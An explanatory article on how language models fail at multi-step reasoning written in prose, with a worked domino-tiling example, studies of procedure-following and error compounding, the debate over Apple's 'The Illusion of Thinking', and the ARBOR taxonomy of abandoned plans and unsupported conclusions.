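# How Language Models Fail When They Reason in Prose: Abandoned Plans, Unsupported Appeals to Known Results, and the Comparison with Programs

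## Reasoning in prose and the ways it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. When a user asks for the product of two large numbers, the model can answer immediately or write out the partial products first. The intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer is called a chain of thought, and the full record of that text for one attempt at one problem is a reasoning trace. Chains of thought have made models much better at problems with many steps. They have also exposed failures in which a model describes a correct method, does not carry it out, and still gives a confident answer.

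The intermediate text matters because a model produces each token with a single pass through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the problem is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-step problem as a chain of states. The solver computes s₁ = f₁(x) from the input x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on until some stopping condition holds. Both the choice of the next step and the number of steps depend on earlier results. A single pass cannot do this in general, because the number of steps can grow without limit while the number of layers is fixed. If the model writes s₁ down, however, the next pass can read it and compute s₂. Wei and colleagues introduced this technique in 2022. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, in an idealised setting, a transformer (the usual design of a language model) that may write t(n)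 tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, t(n) steps.

The text serves as the model's working memory, and nothing checks it for errors. A wrong partial result looks the same as a right one, and every later token depends on it. The stopping condition is also generated text, so a model can write "therefore the answer is" two steps before the work is done.

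A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Sentences in the chain may verify an intermediate result, backtrack or set a subgoal. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied what this training adds, using nine reasoning models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and the base model each was made from. They used the reasoning models' internal activity to sort the sentences in their chains of thought into a handful of categories. Then, as the base model wrote, they nudged it toward the fitting category at points where the two models disagreed about the next token. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics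 scores between base and reasoning model, with nudges at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For the four trained to imitate another model's chains of thought, it recovered 11 per cent. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to verify or backtrack, since the base model could already do both. Dropping a plan too early looks like a fault in this timing. However, the models in the study are small, and the largest commercial ones may differ.

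### What does the computing and what does the checking

When a model reasons in prose, it carries out every step, including calculations, by generating text. If it mistakenly writes 4 × 153 = 602, nothing outside the model recomputes the product. The model may check its own work, but that check is also generated text and can contain errors.

In program-based reasoning, the model writes code and an interpreter, the software that runs code, computes the result. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) names Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts as early methods, which made arithmetic and symbolic work more precise. In tool-assisted reasoning, the model reasons in prose and calls outside tools along the way. The standard form is a loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and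 writes the next thought. Some later systems use reinforcement learning to learn when a tool call is worth making.

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and software verifies every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines the standard as an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that it is a job for a computer. Lean is the most popular formal language among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Taylor uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of formally verified mathematics.

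| Mode | What does the computing | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Prose-based reasoning | The model, token by token | Nothing outside the model |
| Program-based reasoning | An interpreter, running the model's code | The interpreter rejects code that cannot run, but does not test whether the code fits the problem |
| Tool-assisted reasoning | The model for the prose steps, tools for the steps it passes to them | The model, when it reads the tools' results |
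| Machine-checked proof | The model or a person, who must find the proof | Software, for every step; people, for the meaning of the statement |

The last entry in the table still requires human judgment. Lean can establish that a proof proves a given formal statement, but mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement is equivalent to the one they set out to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

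### AI mathematics in late 2026

The systems that make these mistakes also solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the same breakdown can happen with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the matching result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Tao (2026)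 reported that day, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that both proofs have Lean versions. Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. His announcement, quoted in Yates (2026), *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, credits the discovery to "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled it, several independent programs checked it, and one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

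Even work at this level can contain ordinary slips when no proof checker has verified it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers and said each result took about three hours of model work on average (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). About 45 per cent came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that came without Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so their success doesn't show how well a model reasons in prose alone. Research on the failures of prose mostly uses mathematics, puzzles and fixed procedures, where there is a right answer and someone can check the steps, so its findings may not fully carry over to law, medicine or everyday advice.

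### Four questions about a solution

Most benchmarks record only whether the final answer matches an answer key. Nwadike and colleagues argue that this does little to show how a model reached an individual answer, and they want evaluators to judge the reasoning trace as well. There are four questions to ask about a solution, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

An answer key shows only whether the answer is right. One item in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it depends on whether the model has met the phrase "appeal to ignorance". As Nwadike and colleagues remark, even a person could not derive the label from the question.

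To check whether each step is valid, a reader goes line by line and asks whether each line follows from what came before it. A correct subtraction from a wrong number is therefore still a valid step, and the fault belongs to the line where the wrong number first appeared.

An answer is grounded if it follows from the steps shown and from accurately described sources. Even when every step is valid, the steps can stop short of the conclusion. They can also lead to a different number from the one in the last line.

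Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A flawless derivation can still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the answer first and then written steps to fit it. Careful reading can show whether the steps are valid and support the answer, but not whether they produced it. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

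### An example constructed for illustration: tiling a 3 by 10 board

A classic problem is to count the ways dominoes, each covering two squares, can fill a board 3 squares high and 10 wide. The five failed endings further down are invented examples, not model outputs.

Write f(n) for the number of tilings of a 3 by n board. If n is odd the board has an odd number of squares, and f(n) is zero. If n is even, go from the left edge to the first place where a vertical line can cross the whole board without slicing a domino. When that line comes after two columns, the part to its left has 3 tilings. When it comes after four columns, or six, or any larger even number, the part to its left has exactly 2 tilings that allow no earlier line. Adding the cases gives

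f(n) = 3f(n−2) + 2f(n−4) + 2f(n−6) + … + 2f(0).

Subtract the same formula for f(n−2), and almost everything cancels:

f(n) = 4f(n−2) − f(n−4).

The empty board counts as having one tiling, so f(0) = 1, and f(2) = 3. The rest is arithmetic:

- f(4) = 4 × 3 − 1 = 11
- f(6) = 4 × 11 − 3 = 41
- f(8) = 4 × 41 − 11 = 153
- f(10) = 4 × 153 − 41 = 571

The same numbers stand in OEIS's *A001835*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The answer is 571.

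An execution error is a mistake made while carrying out a correctly chosen method. For example, a model might get everything right until the last line and then write 4 × 153 − 41 = 561 instead of 571. A reader who repeats the calculation will find the mistake at once.

A different trace derives the recurrence, reaches 41, and continues with "it grows about fourfold, so 656". Every line up to 41 is valid. The model then commits plan abandonment by leaving a stated method that still worked, with two lines to go. Giving 656 as the answer is also premature finalization, which means committing to an answer that the results so far do not support or even contradict. The fourfold growth is a load-bearing claim, one without which the conclusion no longer follows, and the trace gives no support for it. The trace even contains evidence against it, because 41 divided by 11 is about 3.73. OEIS gives the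 ratio that successive terms approach as 2 + √3, also about 3.73, and two steps at that exact ratio take 41 to 571.06. Rounding the ratio up to 4 makes the answer too large by 85, or 15 per cent.

The model may instead skip the calculation and state that the number of tilings is a well-known value, 2131. This is an appeal to recalled authority, which means supporting a step with a remembered source, theorem or "known result" instead of a derivation. The value is real, but it belongs to the 3 by 12 board, since 4 × 571 − 153 = 2131. The mix-up is easy to make because the encyclopedia's term n counts the tilings of a board of width 2(n−1), so 571 is term 6 and 2131 is term 7. Someone who looked up 2131 would find it in a list of domino tilings and might accept it, since only the width of the board reveals the error.

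The fourth trace contains an arithmetic error in the middle, where it gives f(8) = 4 × 41 − 11 = 143 instead of 153. The next line gives f(10) = 571, but the recurrence would give 531 from 143. A grader that compares only final answers marks this solution correct, yet the answer is not grounded, because it does not follow from the steps shown. Where 571 came from is a question of faithfulness. The model may have had 153 available internally and written it down wrongly, or it may have seen the sequence in training and needed no calculation. Nwadike and colleagues discuss the second possibility as contamination, the presence of test material in training data, and mention work that replaces fixed questions with many controlled variants. Here that would mean asking about boards of other widths.

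Finally, a model that works by program might write this Python code:

```
a, b = 1, 3                # f(0) and f(2)
for n in range(4, 10, 2):
    a, b = b, 4*b - a
print(b)
```

The program prints 153. A Python range stops before its upper limit, so the loop runs for n = 4, 6 and 8 but not 10. The recurrence and the arithmetic are both correct, so this too is an execution error, this time in the code. The program ends without an error message, and 153 is the correct number of tilings for a 3 by 8 board. Changing the 10 to 11 fixes the error.

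## Knowing the method and failing to carry it out

Suppose a model is asked for the area of a room that measures 14 by 23. If it multiplies the two sides but gets 312 instead of 322, it has made an execution error, whereas if it adds the sides, it has chosen the wrong method. A calculator would prevent the first error but not the second, because it carries out whatever operation it is given.

Puzzles that require a full list of moves make it easy to see where an attempt went wrong, because a program can find the first illegal move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, documents an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the version with 7 disks, which needs 127 moves. The model's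 first 22 moves were correct. The shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, but at move 23 the model illegally moved disk 5. It then listed about 40 more moves, many of them invalid, and wrote as move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although 63 moves are only enough for 6 disks.

The model may have memorised the opening of a famous solution without knowing the rule behind it, so this apparent execution error may be a gap in knowledge. A better test of execution is to give the model the complete procedure and ask it only to follow the steps.

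### Following a procedure that the prompt supplies

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, built such a test from arithmetic. Each problem gives two numbers, x and y, and a numbered list of steps. The procedure sets S₁ = x and S₂ = y, and every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier values. For x = 5 and y = 8, one sample procedure runs as follows:

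- S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 13
- S₄ = S₂ × S₃ = 104
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ = 13
- S₆ = S₅ − S₂ = 5
- S₇ = S₂ × S₆ = 40

Panda and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 problems with procedures of 5 to 95 steps. They instructed each model to carry out the steps in order, show every intermediate value and put the final number between answer tags. The models did not have to devise a plan or use outside knowledge.

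On average, the models' first answer was right for 63 per cent of the 5-step procedures and 20 per cent of the 95-step ones. Accuracy also fell by 23.85 percentage points when a step could use any of the last seven values instead of only the latest. This suggests that models have trouble finding the right earlier number in their own text. However, the longer look-backs appear only in procedures that mix all four operations, and mixed procedures scored about 22 points below those with a single operation. If the latest-value baseline includes the single-operation procedures, part of the drop comes from the mixing.

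Many of the failures were replies with no readable answer, which count as wrong. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and the longest procedures. Longer procedures also produced more traces with fewer numbered steps than the procedure had, and some of these are cases of plan abandonment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often put its answer near the start of the reply without writing out the steps. The step counts are rough because Panda and colleagues obtained them by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, so a model that abbreviated its working would appear to have skipped steps.

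Once a model had given a wrong answer, it almost never replaced it with a right one. Panda and colleagues scored each reply twice, by whether its first tagged answer was right and by whether any tagged answer was right. The two accuracies differed by about 0.0003 on average. This comparison cannot detect any corrections a model made in its working before its first tagged answer.

The 20 per cent figure partly reflects the size of the numbers. Long chains of multiplication produce results that range over 10¹⁹⁰ in magnitude, and a reply has to match the reference to three decimal places. Procedures with only addition or only subtraction scored about 35 points higher than those with only multiplication or division, and several models still scored high on the long ones. The study also leaves out tools and the leading commercial models. It shows that models can fail to follow a procedure they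 are given, but on a bookkeeping task with small numbers, scores would probably fall more slowly as the procedures got longer.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 1 − e, provided that every earlier step was right. The chance that it gets m steps right is then (1 − e)ᵐ. With an error rate of 2 per cent, it completes 22 steps correctly about 64 per cent of the time and 50 steps about 36 per cent of the time. Lowering the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent roughly doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing correctly, from 34 to 69.

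This formula fits Panda and colleagues' averages badly. To get 63 per cent of 5-step procedures right, a model would need an error rate of about 9 per cent per step. At that rate it would complete a 95-step procedure about once in 6,500 attempts, but the measured figure was one in five. The average combines strong models with weak ones and addition with multiplication, so some runs fail almost at once and others hardly ever fail. An average curve like this can't be used to work out the error rate of any single model.

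Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the error rate also rises as a trace gets longer. They write the error rate at step i as e₀ + g·i/L. Here e₀ is the baseline error rate, g is the rate at which the model's use of earlier text deteriorates, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of the states it has written down. The chance that all m steps succeed is the product of the success rates at each step. Since 1 − x is never larger than exp(−x), that product is at most exp(−sum of the error rates). The numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, so

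P(all m steps correct) ≤ exp(−m·e₀ − g·m(m + 1)/(2L)).

With e₀ = 0.02 and g/L = 0.001, the exponent at 22 steps is −0.44 − 0.253 = −0.693, so the chance of a flawless trace is 50 per cent. At 50 steps the exponent is −1 − 1.275 = −2.275, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. It stays above 95 per cent for only about two steps.

Guo and colleagues fitted e₀ and the ratio g/L to the results of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 5,000 puzzles. The data cannot separate g from L, so they assumed g = 0.15 and L = 150. They inferred the error rates from the fall in overall accuracy and did not measure how often a step fails when all earlier steps were correct. The formula limits the chance of an error-free trace, while the accuracy figures count correct final states, which a model can sometimes reach despite an error. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles at 10 steps and 34 per cent at 30.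 The formula gives 77 and 34 per cent, but close agreement is expected because the curve was fitted to the same data.

Guo and colleagues explain the growth in errors through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They argue that as the trace grows, the weight spreads over more tokens and the relevant ones get less of it. They measured this spread in five open models and found that it rose steadily with each step. However, they estimate that this rise accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention to the key tokens, which they did not measure separately. Their evidence therefore supports the formula better as a description of the curve than as an explanation of its cause.

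In the puzzles, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. It must both find the swaps and keep track of the list, so the puzzles test more than execution, although the simple rule of repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works. Guo and colleagues also used tasks that need only execution. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50 per cent at 21 steps when it had to simulate a simple automaton (a machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules), and at 19 steps when it had to trace the variables in a Python program. These lengths are close to the 22 steps in the swapping puzzles, which suggests that finding the swaps was not the main difficulty.

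On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models in the study solved 17 to 42 per cent unaided and 76 to 94 per cent with access to an exact solver. The solver returned the entire solution, so the model only had to call it and copy the result. Less complete tools would help less. Encouraging the models to reason longer added at most about one point. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 correct traces. It gained 6.2 points on puzzles that needed up to 10 swaps but only 0.9 on those that needed more than 20. They interpret this as a sign of an architectural limit, but results from one small model trained on 5,000 examples are weak evidence for that.

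They also sorted 2,847 failed traces by type of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of failed traces |
|---|---|
| The model loses track of an item's position | 35% |
| The model intends the right operation but carries it out wrongly | 27% |
| The model declares success before it reaches the target | 21% |
| The model returns to states it has already visited | 11% |
| The model writes a state that cannot exist | 6% |

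In one trace the model swapped the second and third items of the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. It should have written 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but it wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and continued from there. The failures in the top two rows, 62 per cent of the sample, are plainly execution errors. Declaring success too early is closer to premature finalization. The sample gives short and long puzzles equal weight, so the shares would differ in a set made up mostly of short problems.

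### Errors that lead to more errors

In the same traces, a step was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after a wrong one. A mistake in the text may make the next mistake more likely, or the errors may cluster in the harder puzzles.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting errors. They gave models a table that assigns a number to each word, then named words turn by turn for the model to look up and add to a running total, so the model had the plan and all the knowledge it needed. When the earlier turns contained planted mistakes, models made more mistakes later on, and making the models larger did not remove the effect. Reasoning models did not show this effect. They could also carry out far more steps in one reply, with GPT-5 passing 1,000. In the swapping puzzles, GPT-4o reached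 50 per cent at 22 steps, though a running total requires the model to keep track of only one number.

### A different error curve

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, also found that a constant error rate per token fits the data badly, but they propose a different curve. In their model, small inaccuracies in attention build up in proportion to the length of the task, c. The output stays correct until the accumulated error crosses a threshold, because the model has to pick one token from a fixed list, and a slightly wrong internal value still leads to the right token. Two numbers describe the curve. One is r, a measure of the noise per token, and the other is q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The accuracy is

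a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ(s) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from zero to infinity and γ(s, y) is the same integral stopped at y. The formula is the probability that the squares of q random errors, each drawn from a bell curve that widens as c grows, add up to less than the threshold. For q = 2 it reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table below compares the chance of success under the three formulas. The last column uses q = 2 and sets r so that accuracy is 50 per cent at 22 steps. This column illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a fit to data.

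| Steps | Constant 2% error | Growing error (Guo and colleagues) | Accumulated noise (Raju and Netrapalli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 97% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 31% |
| 50 | 36% | 10% | 13% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.1% | 3% |

If errors accumulate as noise, a model is nearly perfect on short tasks but declines quickly as tasks get longer, so a good record at 10 steps is poor evidence of how it will do at 30. Success on very long tasks is rare, but less rare than the growing-error formula predicts. The last row for that formula is beyond the 60 steps that Guo and colleagues tested.

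Raju and Netrapalli tested their curve with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, binary addition and multiplying a long number by 7869. The curve fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers. The curve fitted again when they made the model follow a single digit-by-digit method, which supports their suspicion. However, the fit does not establish how the errors build up, because a version in which they build up more slowly, with the square root of the length, fitted about as well with larger values of q.

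Their account also suggested that labeling the digits would help a model keep track of where each one belongs. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, was labeled x². With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. Flash already knew how to multiply, and the new layout made the steps easier to carry out.

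### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), drew wide attention to these questions in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line trade places, and in Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

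Accuracy fell to near zero beyond some puzzle size for all the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at 7 or 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same size. The failures were also erratic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, although the procedure is the same. Shojaee and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

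In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, almost all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

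The River Crossing objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and notes that the models already failed with three, where the solution has 11 moves. The objection about length explains fewer of the failures. The revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models had already failed with far fewer. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the token limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. That could explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes an illegal move at move 40.

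Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the failures. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 per cent under normal sampling. Critics also argued that supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm adds nothing because models have already memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no meaningful gain.

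Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated parts of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position where the previous one ended. The model still began to struggle at around 8 disks. Two copies working in dialogue began to struggle at 4. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Each setting had only 10 trials, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the result suggests that output length is not the whole explanation.

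Their River Crossing results show that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, yet often failed with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same pattern, so the solver only has to remember which pair is next. In the Tower of Hanoi, it has to keep track of every disk, and in River Crossing with a three-seat boat, it has to search for a safe order. This agrees with Panda and colleagues' finding that steps which depend on older values are harder to execute.

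Raju and Netrapalli later gave three models an explicit rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. The move number is written in binary, and the position of the first 1 from the right gives the disk to move, counting from the smallest. Move 22 is 10110, so the second-smallest disk moves, and move 23 is 10111, so the smallest one does. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the same curve as in most of their other tasks. They conclude that the collapse comes from small random errors accumulating, not from a sudden breakdown in reasoning.

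Much of the dispute is therefore about what "reasoning" means. The models Lawsen tested could write a correct program for 15 disks, while the models Shojaee and colleagues tested, some of them the same, could not list the moves for 9 or 10. Both results are to be expected if models know the method but make mistakes when they carry it out in prose. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. A program is the better choice for someone who only needs the right list of moves.

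The systems of late 2026 can probably follow much longer procedures than these models could, because a small drop in the error rate per step greatly extends the length a model can manage. The models in the Apple dispute date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones in the other experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, appeared around the turn of 2026.

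## Plans abandoned before they are finished

In the 24 Game, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted the game with 1, 7, 8 and 12. The model started with 12 × 2 and tried to make 2 from 1 and 7. It calculated 7 − 1 = 6, mentioned dividing 7 by something, and then moved on to 12 − 8 = 4. It never ruled out multiplying 12 by 2, which would have worked because 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) = 24.

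This is plan abandonment rather than an execution error, because the model made no arithmetic mistake and dropped a method that still worked.

Changing course is often the right decision. If the model had started with 12 × 7 = 84, it would have been right to try something else, since no combination of 84, 8 and 1 makes 24. It might still have used the same words to change course. Abandoning a plan is therefore a failure only if the plan could still have led to a solution, and a reader often has to solve the rest of the problem to find out.

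A trace can also break off in the middle of a good plan because it reaches its token limit, but then the model has not abandoned the plan. Premature finalization, by contrast, is a fault in the answer. It often accompanies plan abandonment, as in the tiling example, but a model can also abandon one good plan, find another and answer correctly, or commit to a baseless answer without ever having had a workable plan.

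### Underthinking

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" for cases where a model switches between approaches without following promising ones far enough. (*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) uses the same word to mean reasoning too little about hard problems.) Wang, Liu and colleagues studied two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as right ones and changed approach about five times as often.

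Problem difficulty alone could explain this pattern, because harder problems lead to more searching and more wrong answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the discarded approaches could have worked. They used one language model to cut each trace into "thoughts" wherever the approach actually changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". Two other models received the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and rated whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one of the two gave it the top rating. By this measure, more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

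They also defined an underthinking score. For each of the N wrong responses, let T be its length in tokens and T̂ the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. The score is the average of the share that comes afterwards:

ξ = (1/N) · Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ).

A response with no correct thought adds nothing to the score, because T̂ equals T. In one example, QwQ had to find the points where two ellipses intersect. Its first thought, which took 411 tokens, was to set the two expressions equal, and this would have worked. But the model went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7681, or about 0.95.

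The ratings are too unreliable to support the 70 per cent figure on their own. When Wang and colleagues tested their raters on thoughts with a known outcome, the raters wrongly accepted about 18 per cent of the bad ones. If such errors are independent, a response with seven bad thoughts has about a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one that the raters accept as correct. Long wrong responses often contain more than seven thoughts.

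### How ARBOR tests whether a plan could still work

Li and colleagues replaced this judgment with a calculation. They used three kinds of puzzle for which a program can check whether a solution is still reachable: the 24 Game, ZebraLogic and PlanBench. In ZebraLogic, clues determine who lives in which house and what each person drinks or owns. PlanBench problems require a sequence of actions, such as moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Qwen3-8B attempted each puzzle three times, and the main analysis covers 11,718 traces.

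ARBOR first has another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, label every step of a trace with one of seven operations. A step may derive a result, assume a hypothesis, verify something, prune (rule out) a possibility, confirm an answer, restate an earlier result, or only make a remark. The labeling model also rewrites each step's content in a standard form, so two differently worded sentences placing Bob in house 5 become the same fact.

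An ordinary program then uses these labels to build a tree. Each intermediate result or hypothesis becomes a node, attached to the node it depends on. New assumptions open branches, and pruning closes them. Each node also stores the puzzle's state at that point, such as the unused numbers or the position of every block.

The program tests whether each node is viable, meaning that it can still lead to a correct and complete solution. In ZebraLogic, the program compares the state with the puzzle's only solution. In the 24 Game, it tries the possible calculations with the remaining numbers, and in PlanBench, it runs a planner. It also tests whether each derived result follows from the state and the rules, and whether each answer the model commits to is correct.

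Finally, ARBOR compares each step with the tree before that step. With 1, 7, 8 and 12, the idea of multiplying 12 by 2 is a branch that leaves 1, 7 and 8 unused. Those three numbers can make 2, so the branch is viable, and the move to 12 − 8 = 4 counts as branch abandonment. If they could not make 2, ARBOR would have recorded no failure.

Li and colleagues define eleven types of failure and give two measures of harm for each. One of these, the extended cost, is the median share of a trace's tokens that follow from the failure, taken over all cases. For an abandoned branch, it covers everything the model writes after leaving the branch until it returns or the trace ends. For a faulty deduction, it covers the later steps that build on it.

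The odds ratio measures how strongly a failure is associated with a wrong final answer. The odds of a wrong answer are the number of wrong traces divided by the number of correct ones. The odds ratio divides the odds for traces with the failure by the odds for traces without it, for the same kind of puzzle and the same length of trace. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same. For example, if 20 in 100 traces without the failure end in a wrong answer, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. A ratio of 1.24 then puts the odds for traces with the failure at 0.31, or about 24 wrong traces in 100, while a ratio of 10 puts them at 2.5, or about 71 in 100.

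| Group | Failure | What the model does | Extended cost | Odds ratio, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Re-derivation | Derives a result it already has | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Derive-after-prune | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Repetition | Redundant re-verification | Checks a result again although nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Repetition | Subgoal churn | Sets the same subgoal again without progress | 0.3% | 1.28 |
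| Underthinking | Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that can still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Underthinking | Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal and never completes it | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Underthinking | Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or checking although it has a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Unsupported deduction | Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 |
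| Unsupported deduction | Infeasible derivation | Derives something that its results do not allow | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Unsupported deduction | False rejection | Rules out a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Unsupported deduction | False verdict | Records a check whose outcome its results contradict | 0.4% | 1.70 |

### What abandoning a plan costs

Qwen3-8B abandoned at least one viable branch in 47 per cent of its traces. In the 24 Game, it only explicitly ruled out the branch it was abandoning about a tenth of the time. The rate of abandonment was about the same for models in the same family with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

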